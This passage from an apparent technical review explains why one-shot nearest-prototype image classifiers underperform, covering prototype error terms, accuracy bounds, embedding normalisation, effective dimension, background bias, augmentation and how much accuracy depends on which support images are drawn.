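At one shot, 57% of the variance comes from the term $2q\cdot(u-v)$, which is large and negative when the query deviates from its class in the same way as the wrong support image. For example, a lion in the snow may lie closer to a golden retriever in the snow than to a lion in dry grass. Another 29% comes from the difference in length between $u$ and $v$. If the lion's support image is unusual, all queries are far from it, including lions, and too many are classified as retrievers. Only 7% comes from the query's own deviation along the line between the class centres, which would remain with any number of support images.

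In the same example, the ideal border between the classes is at right angles to the line joining their centres, but the classifier's border is at right angles to the line joining the prototypes. These two lines typically differ by about 70 degrees with one shot and just over 50 with five. The border is also in the wrong place, because it passes midway between the prototypes instead of the centres. Correcting only its position would raise one-shot accuracy from 75% to 79%, while correcting only its angle would raise it to 98%.

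Distance from the class centre is therefore an imperfect measure of how good a prototype is. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) used ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, to test nearest-prototype classification on pairs from 1,000 other classes. Accuracy was 92.0% with one image per class and 98.6% with five. They also made prototypes without images, by mapping a language model's word embeddings of the class names into the space of image embeddings. These prototypes lay further from the class centres than single images did, but their accuracy was higher, at 93.4%. This was because images of a class varied less along the line joining two name-based prototypes than along the line joining two single-image ones.

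A better rule for drawing the border from the same images would not have helped much. Sorscher and colleagues found that typical alternatives did no better than nearest prototypes when examples were few. For two classes with one image each, some of the alternatives give the same border as nearest prototypes, since the widest-margin border and the nearest-neighbour border both lie midway between the two points.

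The support set gives a misleadingly good impression of all this, because random errors push prototypes apart more than they pull them together. Bendou, Gripon and colleagues, in *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification*, prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c_a-c_b\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_b)}{K}$$

The squared distance between two prototypes is biased upwards, even though each prototype is an unbiased estimate of its class centre. In the worked example, the squared distance between one-shot prototypes averages 225 instead of 25, so the classes look about 15 apart when they are 5 apart. Bendou and colleagues estimate a classifier's error rate as $1-\Phi(r/2\sigma)$, where $r$ is the distance between the centres and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each coordinate. With a distance of 15, the formula gives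 an error rate below one in a trillion, but the one-shot classifier's actual error rate is one in four.

Subtracting the expected excess greatly improves predictions on tasks with few images. With only one image per class, however, the support images contain no information about the spread within a class, so the amount to subtract has to come from other data. Also, even the true distance of 5 gives an error rate of 0.6%, which is the rate for a classifier that knows the class centres, whereas a one-shot classifier has to estimate them.

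### A guaranteed minimum accuracy

Cao and colleagues looked for a minimum accuracy that would hold beyond the worked example, for a whole family of cases, in terms of the spread within classes and between them. They assume that the embeddings of each class follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and that all classes have the same covariance matrix, $\Sigma_W$. Unlike in the worked example, the coordinates can have different variances and depend on one another. A second matrix, $\Sigma_B$, describes how the class centres vary around their overall mean.

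The starting point is that accuracy on two random classes is the probability that $\alpha$ is positive. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity with a positive mean can fall below zero. If $m$ is the mean of $\alpha$ and $s^2$ its variance, then

$$\Pr(\alpha>0)\ \ge\ \frac{m^2}{s^2+m^2}$$

For a given pair of classes, the mean is $\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2$, as in the example. Each prototype's error adds $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_W/K$ to its expected squared distance, and the two added terms cancel because the classes have equal covariance. Averaged over random pairs of classes, the mean is $2\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_B$.

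The variance takes more work. For a given pair, Cao and colleagues replace the variance of the difference between the two squared distances with an upper limit, namely twice the sum of their separate variances. Each of those has an exact formula for normal distributions. Averaging over pairs gives their Lemma 2:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\alpha\mid a,b)\big]\ \le\ 8\left(1+\frac1K\right)\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\left[\left(1+\frac1K\right)\Sigma_W+2\Sigma_B\right]\right)$$

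Some pairs of classes are also further apart than others, which adds variance between pairs. Including it turns the denominator of the first inequality into the Lemma 2 term plus the average of $\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^4$, and the result is

$$\text{accuracy}\ \ge\ \frac{4(\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_B)^2}{8\left(1+\frac1K\right)^2\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W^2)+16\left(1+\frac1K\right)\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B)+\mathbb{E}\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^4}$$

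The theorem as printed differs in having only $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)$ in the middle term, which appears to be a mistake. Doubling all the embeddings changes none of the classifier's decisions, so it should leave the bound unchanged, but it multiplies the printed middle term by 4 and every other term by 16. *LFD-ProtoNet* (Mukaiyama, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) restates the bound with the product of both matrices, which agrees with Lemma 2.

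The number of images, $K$, appears in the term $1+1/K$, where the 1 comes from the query image and the $1/K$ from the prototype. The factor in front of $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W^2)$ is proportional to $(1+1/K)^2$, which is 4 at one shot, 1.44 at five and 1 with unlimited images. Spread within classes therefore does the most harm when there is only one image, and adding more images soon makes little difference. Cao and colleagues draw on this to explain why a network trained with many shots does badly when tested with one.

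As a number, the bound is very loose. For the single pair of classes in the worked example, it compares with the actual accuracy as follows:

| | One image | Five images | Known centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum from Cao and colleagues' variance limit | 15% | 31% | 38% |
| Minimum from the exact variance | 31% | 68% | 86% |
| Approximate accuracy | 75% | 93% | 99% |

At one shot the guarantee is 15% accuracy, while a coin toss would score 50% on the same task. About three quarters of the shortfall comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which has to cover distributions much less well behaved than the normal. The rest comes from the bound on the variance, which is 3,600 at one shot when the exact figure is 1,400. The query's own squared deviation $\lVert q\rVert^2$ appears in both squared distances and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, but the bound keeps it in both, as if the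 two terms could add. This is why the guarantee reaches only 38% even for a classifier that uses the true class centres.

The bound gets weaker with more classes. A classifier with $N$ classes must prefer the correct class to each of the $N-1$ others, so the extended bound adds up the $N-1$ pairwise accuracies and subtracts $N-2$. Even with the actual accuracy of 75% for each pair, the bound for a 5-way task is $4\times0.75-3=0$. The bound shows which quantities affect accuracy and in which direction, but it is of little use for predicting accuracy.

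### Unequal classes and the length of embeddings

The assumption of equal covariance removes a problem that real classes have. Photographs of one kind of object can vary much more than photographs of another, and then the two prototype errors no longer cancel in the mean. Hou and Sato (2021), in *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification*, show that for a query from class $a$,

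$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha]=\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2+\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_b-\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_a}{K}$$

The classifier systematically favours the more compact class, whose prototype tends to lie closer to its centre and therefore closer to other images. Suppose that each coordinate in the worked example has a variance of 1.2 in class $a$ and 0.8 in class $b$, so that the within-class variances are 120 and 80. With one image per class, the mean of $\alpha$ is $-15$ for queries from $a$ and 65 for queries from $b$. The classifier gets about 35% of queries from $a$ right and 97% of those from $b$. The average is 66%, nine points lower than when the classes have equal variance. With five images per class, the classifier gets 82% of queries from $a$ and 98% of those from $b$ right.

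Sorscher and colleagues found such lopsided results when classifying two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, from one example of each. Accuracy was 87% on images of one flower and 44% on images of the other. They found the same kind of asymmetry with nearest-neighbour and maximum-margin classifiers, and attributed it to simple classifiers being unable to estimate from a few examples how much a new class varies.

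Hou and Sato also derived a bound that does without both assumptions. They write it as a limit on the error rate:

$$\text{error}\ \le\ 1-\frac{4(\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_B)^2}{\frac4K V_{\text{length}}+\left(\frac4K+\frac{2}{K^2}\right)V_{\text{spread}}+V_{\text{within}}+\mathbb{E}\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^4}$$

$V_{\text{length}}$ is the variance of an embedding's squared length, $\lVert f_\theta(x)\rVert^2$, within a class, averaged over classes. $V_{\text{spread}}$ measures how much the within-class variance differs from class to class. $V_{\text{within}}$ collects several terms, most of which grow with the average within-class variance. (The printed theorem omits one of them, $\frac8K(\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_W)^2$, with $\Sigma_W$ now the average covariance over classes, although it appears in the proof.)

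Hou and Sato also consider the length of the embeddings, which does not appear in Cao and colleagues' bound. They noticed that when a network learns its base classes by ordinary classification, the embeddings of each class stretch out in a streak away from the origin. The usual training loss does not discourage this, because a longer embedding in the right direction still gets the right label. But it makes a nearest-prototype classifier less accurate, since the embeddings of two photographs of the same class can point the same way and still be far apart.

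Hou and Sato tested a remedy called L2 normalisation, which divides every embedding by its own length. With one shot, all prototypes then have the same length, so the comparison depends only on direction. Hou and Sato trained a ResNet-12 on the base classes in the ordinary way and classified by nearest prototype, with and without normalisation. FC100 is another benchmark made from CIFAR-100, with base and novel classes from different broad categories.

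| Dataset | 1-shot, raw | 1-shot, normalised | Gain | 5-shot, raw | 5-shot, normalised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 46.36 | 59.60 | 13.24 | 73.97 | 77.12 | 3.15 |
| tieredImageNet | 50.60 | 64.24 | 13.64 | 78.10 | 81.93 | 3.83 |
| CIFAR-FS | 45.91 | 63.78 | 17.87 | 75.81 | 80.14 | 4.33 |
| FC100 | 31.60 | 40.34 | 8.74 | 52.50 | 56.61 | 4.11 |

On miniImageNet, normalisation cut the gap between one-shot and five-shot accuracy from 27.61 percentage points to 17.52. More than a third of the gap for this backbone therefore came from a property of the embeddings that division can remove, not from how little can be learned about a class from one photograph. The normalised classifier also beat the prototypical network that Hou and Sato trained on episodes, which scored 53.48% at one shot.

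Normalisation barely changed the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, so the bound of Cao and colleagues cannot explain the improvement. But the ratio also matters. Cao and colleagues had proposed a transformation that keeps only the directions in which the base classes differ most relative to the spread within them. With a ResNet-18 on FC100, where the ratio is highest, this raised one-shot accuracy from 35.90% to 48.43%, while normalisation alone reached 40.96%. On miniImageNet, normalisation helped more, adding nearly 13 percentage points, while the transformation added a third of a point.

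Hou and Sato's experiments are more persuasive than their bound. $V_{\text{within}}$ and the last term each add at least $4(\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_B)^2$ to the bound's denominator, however tight the classes are. The fraction therefore never exceeds one half, so the bound cannot guarantee better-than-chance accuracy between two classes. The proof also seems to drop a factor of two, and restoring it would lower the maximum to one third. The formula is still a good reason to examine embedding length, but the evidence that length matters is in the table.

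### Do more dimensions help or hurt?

The literature appears to contradict itself on whether having more dimensions helps or hurts learning from few examples. Cao and colleagues expected one-shot tasks to favour embeddings with few dimensions. In classical learning theory, it takes more examples to reliably place a flat border as the number of dimensions grows, because the border can fit more accidental patterns. But Sorscher and colleagues concluded that new classes are easier to learn from few examples when their images vary in many dimensions.

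The two positions differ in what stays fixed when the number of coordinates in the worked example changes and the centres remain 5 apart. In one, every coordinate keeps its variance of 1, so each new coordinate adds noise. In the other, the total within-class variance stays at 100, so adding coordinates leaves less variance in each.

| Number of coordinates | One-shot accuracy, variance of 1 in each | One-shot accuracy, total variance of 100 |
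|---|---|---|
| 25 | 87% | 63% |
| 100 | 75% | 75% |
| 400 | 64% | 91% |

Extra coordinates on which the classes do not differ make classification worse if they add noise of their own. They improve it if the same total noise is spread over more directions, because random deviations in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. The query's deviation then overlaps little with the error of either prototype, which shrinks the largest term in the variance. Less of the noise also falls along the line between the class centres.

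Sorscher and colleagues' formula holds the total fixed in just this way. They measure everything relative to the radius $R_a$ of class $a$, where $R_a^2$ is in effect its within-class variance, and predict an accuracy of $\Phi(\mathrm{SNR}_a)$ on images of that class. SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_a\approx\frac12\cdot\frac{S+\frac1K\left(\frac{R_b^2}{R_a^2}-1\right)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K D_a}+\frac{O_b}{K}+O_a}}$$

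$S$ is the squared distance between the centres divided by $R_a^2$. The term next to it is the effect Hou and Sato found, which comes from unequal spreads. $O_a$ and $O_b$ measure how much of each class's variation runs along the line between the centres. $O_a$ relates to the query image and is the only source of noise that adding support images does not reduce.

$D_a$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the class varies:

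$$D_a=\frac{(\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_a)^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_a^2)}$$

If 100 coordinates have equal variances, $D_a$ is 100. If one coordinate accounts for half the total variance and the other 99 share the rest equally, $D_a$ drops to about 4. $D_a$ can therefore be far smaller than the number of coordinates in the embedding. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image, but Sorscher and colleagues found that its classes vary in about 35 effective dimensions.

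This definition also reconciles the formula with the bound of Cao and colleagues. Their main penalty for spread within classes is $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W^2)$, which equals the squared total within-class variance divided by $D$. If the total variance is fixed, their bound also improves as the effective dimension rises. They expected fewer dimensions to suit one-shot tasks because of the learning-theory argument, which does not account for how the noise is distributed.

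The formula contains only the dominant terms, and in the worked example it gives 85% at one shot instead of 75%. Part of the difference arises because both classes in the example vary in exactly the same directions. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applies the theory to brain scans, using a fuller version of the formula that includes this overlap between classes. For the worked example, the fuller version gives 79%. The remaining four points come from the difference in length between the prototype errors, which fades quickly as images are added. For real embeddings, the short formula's predictions closely matched the five-shot errors that Sorscher and colleagues measured on pairs of new classes.

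In a trained network, the noise per dimension, the total noise and the distance between class centres all change from layer to layer. Sorscher and colleagues found that new classes became easier to learn in the early layers mainly because their effective dimension grew greatly and less of their variation ran along the line between centres. In the last few layers, the centres moved apart relative to the spread, while the dimension fell again. Accuracy kept rising, so the greater separation outweighed the loss of dimension. St-Yves and colleagues likewise found that dimension accounted for the differences in accuracy across most layers of artificial networks, but that the distance between class centres accounted for them across regions of the human visual cortex.

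## What can a classifier not learn from a single reference image?

Even if the one photograph of a lion lands exactly on the class centre, the prototype is the only thing it gets right. The photograph doesn't show how much lions vary, which parts of the picture are typical of lions, or whether the classifier's learning rate suits the task. Learning any of these from the support set takes at least two labelled images of the same class.

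### What each method reduces to

Most few-shot methods have a step that combines the images of a class, and with one image that step does nothing. This turns a prototypical network into a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest support image. Some other methods use attention to give more weight to the more relevant images in a class. They calculate the weights much as Matching Networks do, but the weights add up to 1 within each class instead of across the whole support set, so a single image gets a weight of 1 whatever its relevance. One-shot episodes can't train the network that scores relevance, because changing the score doesn't change the weight.

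*Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that looks for the object shared by a class's support images. It takes seven random crops from each image, then selects one per image so that the selected crops are as alike as possible. For dalmatians, those should be the crops that contain the dog. With only one image per class, there are no other images to compare, so the method skips this step.

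A class's covariance matrix is also impossible to estimate. The usual formula is

$$\hat\Sigma_k=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(z_i-c_k)(z_i-c_k)^\top$$

With one image, the prototype $c_k$ equals the embedding $z_1$, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. An embedding of 512 numbers has a covariance matrix with 131,328 separate entries, none of which can be estimated from one image. Five images are still too few to estimate the full matrix, but they show some of the spread, in up to four directions.

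Bateni, Goyal and colleagues, in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*, had to work around this. Their classifier, Simple CNAPS, measures distance relative to the spread of each class, so a query can lie far from the prototype of a varied class and still belong to it. For a query with embedding $x$, the distance to class $k$ is

$$d_k(x)=\tfrac12(x-c_k)^\top Q_k^{-1}(x-c_k),\qquad Q_k=\frac{K}{K+1}\hat\Sigma_k+\frac{1}{K+1}\hat\Sigma_{\text{all}}+\beta I$$

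Here $\hat\Sigma_{\text{all}}$ is the covariance of all support images in the task, regardless of class, and $\beta I$ adds some spread in every direction to make the matrix invertible. With many images per class, the class's own covariance dominates. With one image, Bateni and colleagues set that covariance to zero, which leaves $\frac12\hat\Sigma_{\text{all}}+\beta I$ for every class.

Simple CNAPS then treats lions and vases as equally varied. The term $x^\top Q^{-1}x$ is the same for all classes and cancels when the classifier compares distances, so the borders between classes, which can curve when there are more images, become flat. The borrowed covariance, $\hat\Sigma_{\text{all}}$, is also a poor substitute because it comes from single photographs of different things. The difference between a lion and a vase counts as spread, so the classifier gives less weight to the directions in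 which they differ. With two classes, $\hat\Sigma_{\text{all}}$ equals $\frac12\delta\delta^\top$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two support embeddings, and the border is the same as a nearest-prototype classifier's.

On 13 datasets, with varying numbers of images per class, Simple CNAPS averaged 72.2%, compared with 69.6% for the same system with ordinary squared distance. Without $\hat\Sigma_{\text{all}}$ it still averaged 72.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from the class covariances, which a one-shot task cannot supply. On one-shot miniImageNet tasks, Simple CNAPS also beat its predecessor CNAPS, by 82.16% to 77.99%, but there the class covariance cannot be the reason. (Both scores are flattering, because the backbone had already learned from ImageNet, the source of miniImageNet's novel classes.)

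### Dog or grass?

Without a measure of spread, the classifier also can't tell the object from its surroundings. If the only example is a dog on grass, "dog" and "grass" fit the label equally well. A second photograph, of a dog on a sofa, rules out grass as the meaning of the label. The difference between the two photographs' embeddings shows that the class varies in the direction that represents grass, and a class covariance would record that variation.

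Each additional image reduces the number of incidental features that a classifier could mistake for defining features of the class. Suppose a photograph has 20 incidental features, each of which appears independently in 40% of the images of its class. With only that photograph, the classifier cannot rule out any of the 20. On average, 8 of them also appear in a second image, and only about 0.5 appear in all of five images. A prototypical network weakens such features by averaging rather than eliminating them, so a feature found in one image out of five keeps about a fifth of its strength in the prototype.

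The other classes' images help a classifier rule out an irrelevant feature, such as a grass background, only if they share it. In a task with five classes and one support image for each, grass that appears in all five images doesn't favour any class. But if only the dog is on grass, nothing in the support set indicates that the label refers to the dog rather than the grass.

Other knowledge can help a classifier work out which features of the image matter. The backbone may have learned from the base classes that grass is usually background. Class names can help too. In *Few-Shot Image Classification with Multi-Facet Prototypes*, Yan, Bouraoui and colleagues (2021) divided the coordinates of the embedding into groups that tend to matter for the same tasks, and trained a network to predict from the class names how much each group should count. Colour might matter more for a desert, for example,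 and shape for a cat. On miniImageNet, their version of a prototypical network scored 63.21% with one image per class, compared with 56.52% for the standard version. With five images per class the scores were 77.84% and 74.28%, so the gain from using the names was almost twice as large with one image.

A single support image from a collection such as ImageNet may mainly show something other than the object its label names. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, and the label, typically taken from the search query that found the picture, often does not match the most prominent one.

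### Experiments with backgrounds

To measure the effect of backgrounds, Luo and colleagues hand-cropped miniImageNet photographs to the smallest box around the object, using 100 images from each of 27 base classes and 40 from each of the 20 novel classes. They trained classifiers with a ResNet-12 backbone on original or cropped images and tested them on both versions of the novel classes. The cosine classifier in the table learns the base classes in the ordinary way, then compares the directions of embeddings. Exemplar instead learns to match altered views of the same image.

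| Classifier | Training images | 1-shot, original | 1-shot, cropped | Gain | 5-shot, original | 5-shot, cropped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 27 classes, original | 40.57 | 44.24 | 3.67 | 52.74 | 56.75 | 4.01 |
| Prototypical network | 27 classes, cropped | 40.25 | 46.93 | 6.68 | 53.25 | 61.16 | 7.91 |
| Cosine classifier | 27 classes, original | 45.29 | 49.03 | 3.74 | 62.73 | 66.75 | 4.02 |
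| Cosine classifier | 27 classes, cropped | 44.84 | 52.22 | 7.38 | 60.85 | 68.65 | 7.80 |
| Cosine classifier | All 64 classes, original | 62.67 | 66.69 | 4.02 | 80.22 | 82.86 | 2.64 |
| Exemplar | All 64 classes, original | 61.14 | 70.14 | 9.00 | 78.13 | 85.12 | 6.99 |

Cropping the test images raised accuracy in every case, by about as much with five images per class as with one. For the cosine classifier trained on all 64 classes, cropping narrowed the gap between one-shot and five-shot accuracy only from 17.55 to 16.17 points. Backgrounds therefore cause many mistakes, but on this evidence they explain little of the accuracy lost with one image instead of five.

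However, the experiment crops the query images too, so it does not isolate the effect of the support image. A dog in a cluttered scene is hard to recognise no matter how many examples the classifier has. Cropping also makes the object larger in the frame, which may account for some of the gain.

In *Object-Centric Cropping for Visual Few-Shot Classification*, Abdali, Boguslawski and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the support image by leaving the test images unchanged in their main experiment. They paired each support image with a crop around the object, leaving a small margin, and trained a last layer on CLIP features from both versions. With one labelled image for each of five classes, this raised accuracy by about 5 points on Pascal VOC, where most photographs contain several kinds of object, and by about 2 points on ImageNet and CUB. The gain tended to shrink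 as labelled images were added, as one would expect if what the images have in common is already clear from several examples. On Pascal VOC, marking the object in five images raised accuracy about as much as labelling three more images.

Additional images help less if they all share the same incidental feature. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, used a captioning model to list the objects and properties in each photograph. They then built tasks in which all the support images of a class share such a feature, such as water for lions. The query images of lions contain no water, and some contain the incidental feature of another class's support images. They measured worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the lowest-scoring class in each task, averaged over tasks. Across ten methods on miniImageNet, it rose from 22% with one image per class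 to 44% with five on ordinary random tasks, but only from 15% to 29% on the biased ones.

Some of that difference may come from the choice of query images, which are harder in the biased tasks. Zheng and colleagues also note that their procedure allows little control over bias with one image per class. Even in a random one-shot task, every feature of the lion's support image always appears with the label "lion".

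The same weakness appears with larger collections and newer models. *MetaCoCo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 175,637 photographs of 100 classes in labelled contexts, such as dogs in snow or on rock. Existing methods did much worse on it when the link between class and context changed. For audio, *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixes each sound with a quieter background. Many few-shot methods lost much of their accuracy when the backgrounds differed between support and query examples, even with large pre-trained audio models. Recent evidence for images is thinner. *FVG-PT* (2026) gives examples where CLIP, after tuning on labelled images, misclassifies a photograph and its attention has drifted away from the main object, but these selected cases don't show how common the problem is.

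### Why crops and flips are not new examples

Cropping, flipping or recolouring a photograph of an animal produces more examples, but they all show the same animal in the same pose and light, so their embeddings deviate from the class centre in much the same way. Yan (2026), in *Cross-polarization pairing for label-free few-shot rock thin-section classification*, measured the similarity of such copies for thin sections, which are slices of rock photographed through a microscope. A crop and an altered copy of it had an average cosine similarity of 0.931, compared with 0.768 for two slides of the same rock type.

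By a rough estimate from these figures, the copies add little. For embeddings of length 1, the within-class variance is about $1-0.768=0.232$, and two copies share about $0.931-0.768=0.163$ of it, so their deviations from the class mean have a correlation of about 0.70. By the earlier formula for correlated images, five copies reduce the squared error of the prototype to 76% of its one-image value, and no number of copies can reduce it below 70%. Five independent slides would reduce it to 20%.

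Photographs from miniImageNet show a similar pattern. When Luo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of seven crops of each image, the one-shot accuracy of a prototypical network rose from 60.19% to 63.97%. With five images per class and no averaging, accuracy was 75.50%, so the crops gave about a quarter of the improvement that four more photographs did. Averaging still added 3.40 points when there were five photographs per class, which suggests that it mostly improves the embedding of each image rather than making up for missing images.

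Separate photographs can be almost as dependent on each other as crops of one image. In the thin-section collection, each rock type has three slides, and each slide has one field of view, photographed at seven angles under cross-polarised light within about five minutes. In Yan's cross-slide test, all the support images of a class came from one slide and the queries came from the other two. A network pre-trained on ImageNet scored 84.96% with one image per class and 86.43% with five, a gain of only 1.47 points. Of the five methods that trained this network further, four raised its accuracy, but none raised the gain from extra images, which stayed between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

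When support and query images could come from any slide, the pre-trained network improved much more, from 89.49% to 97.31%. This 7.82-point gain cannot all be credited to more varied support images, because the test also lets the classifier recognise a field of view it has already seen. If images are drawn at random, a query in a one-shot task has a 30% chance of sharing a slide with the support image of its class. With five support images, the chance of sharing a slide with at least one of them is 87%.

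The cross-slide result supports the point about independence, since four more photographs of the same grains added very little. But comparing the two tests does not show how much four independent photographs would have added. Measuring that would require testing on queries from the third slide, first with support images from the other two slides and then with support images from only one. Yan ran a 20-way test with support images from two slides but reports no matching one-slide test.

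### No labelled image left for choosing settings

Fine-tuning a classifier requires choosing a learning rate and when to stop, but a one-shot support set has no spare image for checking either choice. Having more images per class makes a rough but useful check possible. With two per class, a program can train on one image from each class and test on the other, then swap them. In a 5-way task this gives ten predictions, so a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 15 points. With five images per class, leaving out one image at a time gives 25 predictions and a standard error of about 10 points.

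The settings used to adapt a pre-trained network can greatly affect one-shot accuracy. Yan adapted one to unidentified rock slides by treating each slide as its own class. With a low learning rate and 1,500 steps, one-shot accuracy on new rock types rose from 84.96% to 87.32%. With a learning rate ten times higher, 4,000 steps and more of the network free to change, it fell to 76.03%. Training-task accuracy did not reflect this drop, as it came close to 100% within 1,000 steps. The best settings also depended on the method, since a network trained with rock labels did slightly better with the more aggressive ones. Yan adapted the network before it saw a support set, but fine-tuning on support images involves similar choices.

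Researchers usually get the missing information from other classes or datasets. Yan scored the network every 100 steps on tasks from ten other rock types, whose labels were known, and kept the best version. *PhaseCLIP* (2026), a comparison of methods for classifying satellite photographs with 1 to 32 images per class, uses each method's recommended settings. Both approaches assume that what worked on other classes or datasets will work on the new ones, and researchers cannot test that assumption with a one-shot support set.

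Another approach is to make extra examples from the single image. *Selective, Regularized, and Calibrated* (2026) describes a method for outlining objects in pictures, which scores parts of its model by leaving out one support image at a time. When there is only one, the method pastes the object at random places in the same picture to create more. These copies can test whether the model finds the same object in a new position, but not whether it would recognise a different object of the same class.

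## Why does accuracy depend so strongly on which image is drawn?

Swapping one support image for another can greatly change a one-shot classifier's accuracy, even if the classes, backbone and query images stay the same. *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun, 2021) searches for the best and worst support images for a range of trained classifiers.

They worked with 5-way tasks and split the 600 images of each class into 400 candidate support images and 200 query images. With one image per class, that allows about 10 trillion support sets, so they used a greedy search, which changes one image at a time. To find the worst images, the search starts from a random support set, tries all 400 candidates for the first class, and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy on the query images. Then it does the same for the second class, with the first image fixed,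 and so on through all five. Three passes take at most 6,000 trials. To find the best images, the search keeps the candidate that gives the highest accuracy instead.

In one CIFAR-FS task, MetaOptNet-SVM, a classifier that draws the widest-margin border between the support embeddings, had 73.5% accuracy with the initial support set. Changing only the picture of a snail lowered accuracy to 53.8%, and then changing the picture of a red pepper lowered it to 37%. After one pass through the five classes, accuracy was 2.9%.

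The table shows results for prototypical networks, averaged over 500 tasks for the one-shot searches and 100 tasks for the others. The average column comes from random support sets.

| Dataset | Images per class | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 1 | 4.69 | 53.42 | 76.46 |
| | 5 | 9.53 | 70.60 | 85.33 |
| | 10 | 15.39 | 75.91 | 87.31 |
| CIFAR-FS | 1 | 5.06 | 63.80 | 84.88 |
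| | 5 | 18.28 | 80.06 | 90.41 |
| | 10 | 27.32 | 82.95 | 91.44 |
| FC100 | 1 | 5.25 | 37.21 | 59.75 |
| | 5 | 5.57 | 50.49 | 70.31 |
| | 10 | 9.93 | 56.15 | 72.94 |

On all three datasets, the best single image per class beat ten random images per class. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the best images, because the search picked them for their accuracy on the same query images used to score them. Methods with higher average accuracy also did badly on the worst sets. Across the six methods, average one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet ranged from 45.03% to 59.03%, but the worst sets all scored between 4.46% and 6.10%.

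Accuracy on the worst support set improves little with more images per class, partly because a search for the worst set then has more sets to choose from. With 400 images in a class, there are 400 ways to pick one image but 83 billion ways to pick five. Bad support sets can therefore become much rarer while the worst one remains very bad.

Random guessing would score 20%, so the worst support images make the classifier worse than chance. The two-class example with centres 5 apart suggests how. Among 400 images, the most extreme lie about 3 from their class centre along the line between the centres. If each class's support image lies 3 towards the other class, the prototypes' order along that line reverses, and accuracy falls to about 43%, compared with 50% for guessing between two classes.

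### Ordinary images in unlikely combinations

Agarwal and colleagues found that the worst images were correctly labelled and mostly typical of their classes, with a few exceptions such as a mobile phone labelled "telephone" and a greyscale picture of a girl. A few odd pictures could not explain the ten-shot results, because the search had to find ten different images of every class. In one CIFAR-FS task, after the search had chosen bad images for two classes, none of the 400 candidates for the third raised accuracy above 50%.

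They also report that 3,335 of the 3,991 support sets tried in one search scored below 50%. This is little evidence of how common such sets are, because the search was designed to find them. At every step it uses the query labels, which nobody has in practice, and it finds extremes that a random draw would almost never produce.

The ± values in the tables would help show how rare these extremes are, but they don't all seem to measure the same thing. The appendix describes them as standard deviations across tasks, but the value for prototypical networks is probably a 95% margin on the mean. Their average one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet is listed as 53.42 ± 0.59, compared with 47.13 ± 8.78 for MAML. If 0.59 were a standard deviation, nearly all random tasks would score between 52% and 55%, which is far too narrow a range for one-shot tasks. If it is a 95% margin over 1,000 tasks, the standard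 deviation is 9.5 points.

The worst-case accuracy of 4.69% is then about five standard deviations below the average. If accuracy followed a normal distribution that far out, which is a big assumption, about one random draw in seven million would be as bad. That would still be more than a million of the ten trillion possible support sets.

Unlucky random draws have a milder effect. Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, ran 500 random one-shot episodes on miniImageNet with a method that uses base classes to generate extra training examples. Accuracy averaged 68.96% and ranged from 37.33% to nearly 100%. For six published methods, accuracy in the worst of 500 episodes was between 24% and 39%. Fu and colleagues propose worst-case accuracy as a standard measure, though a measure based on a single episode is noisy.

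Those episodes also differed in their classes, and some classes are much easier to tell apart than others. Bontonou and colleagues separated the effect of the classes from that of the support images on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.02 points when they kept the classes and redrew the support images, and 4.37 points when they redrew the classes but fixed the support images within each class. Each run also used 250 new query images, which could account for most of the 2.02 points. The choice of support images mattered slightly more for similar classes and hardly at all for very different ones.

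In the results of Malo and colleagues, the choice of classes and support images together accounted for a standard deviation in accuracy of about 8.3 points at one shot and 5.8 at five. If the choice of classes matters equally in both cases, the choice of a single image per class accounts for a standard deviation of roughly 6 points or more. Two people who each photographed the same five things once would then typically get accuracies about 7 points apart.

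Large pre-trained models have not removed this variation. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports one-shot results for CLIP over three random seeds. The ± values reach 6.2 points on the satellite images of EuroSAT but stay below 1 on ImageNet, probably because lucky and unlucky draws average out over 1,000 classes. However, a new seed may also change the training, which can affect accuracy even when the images stay the same. *Fair Comparison* (2021) trained ten models on each set of bird photographs, and with few images per species, accuracy varied by several points between runs.

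### Why separable classes can still fail

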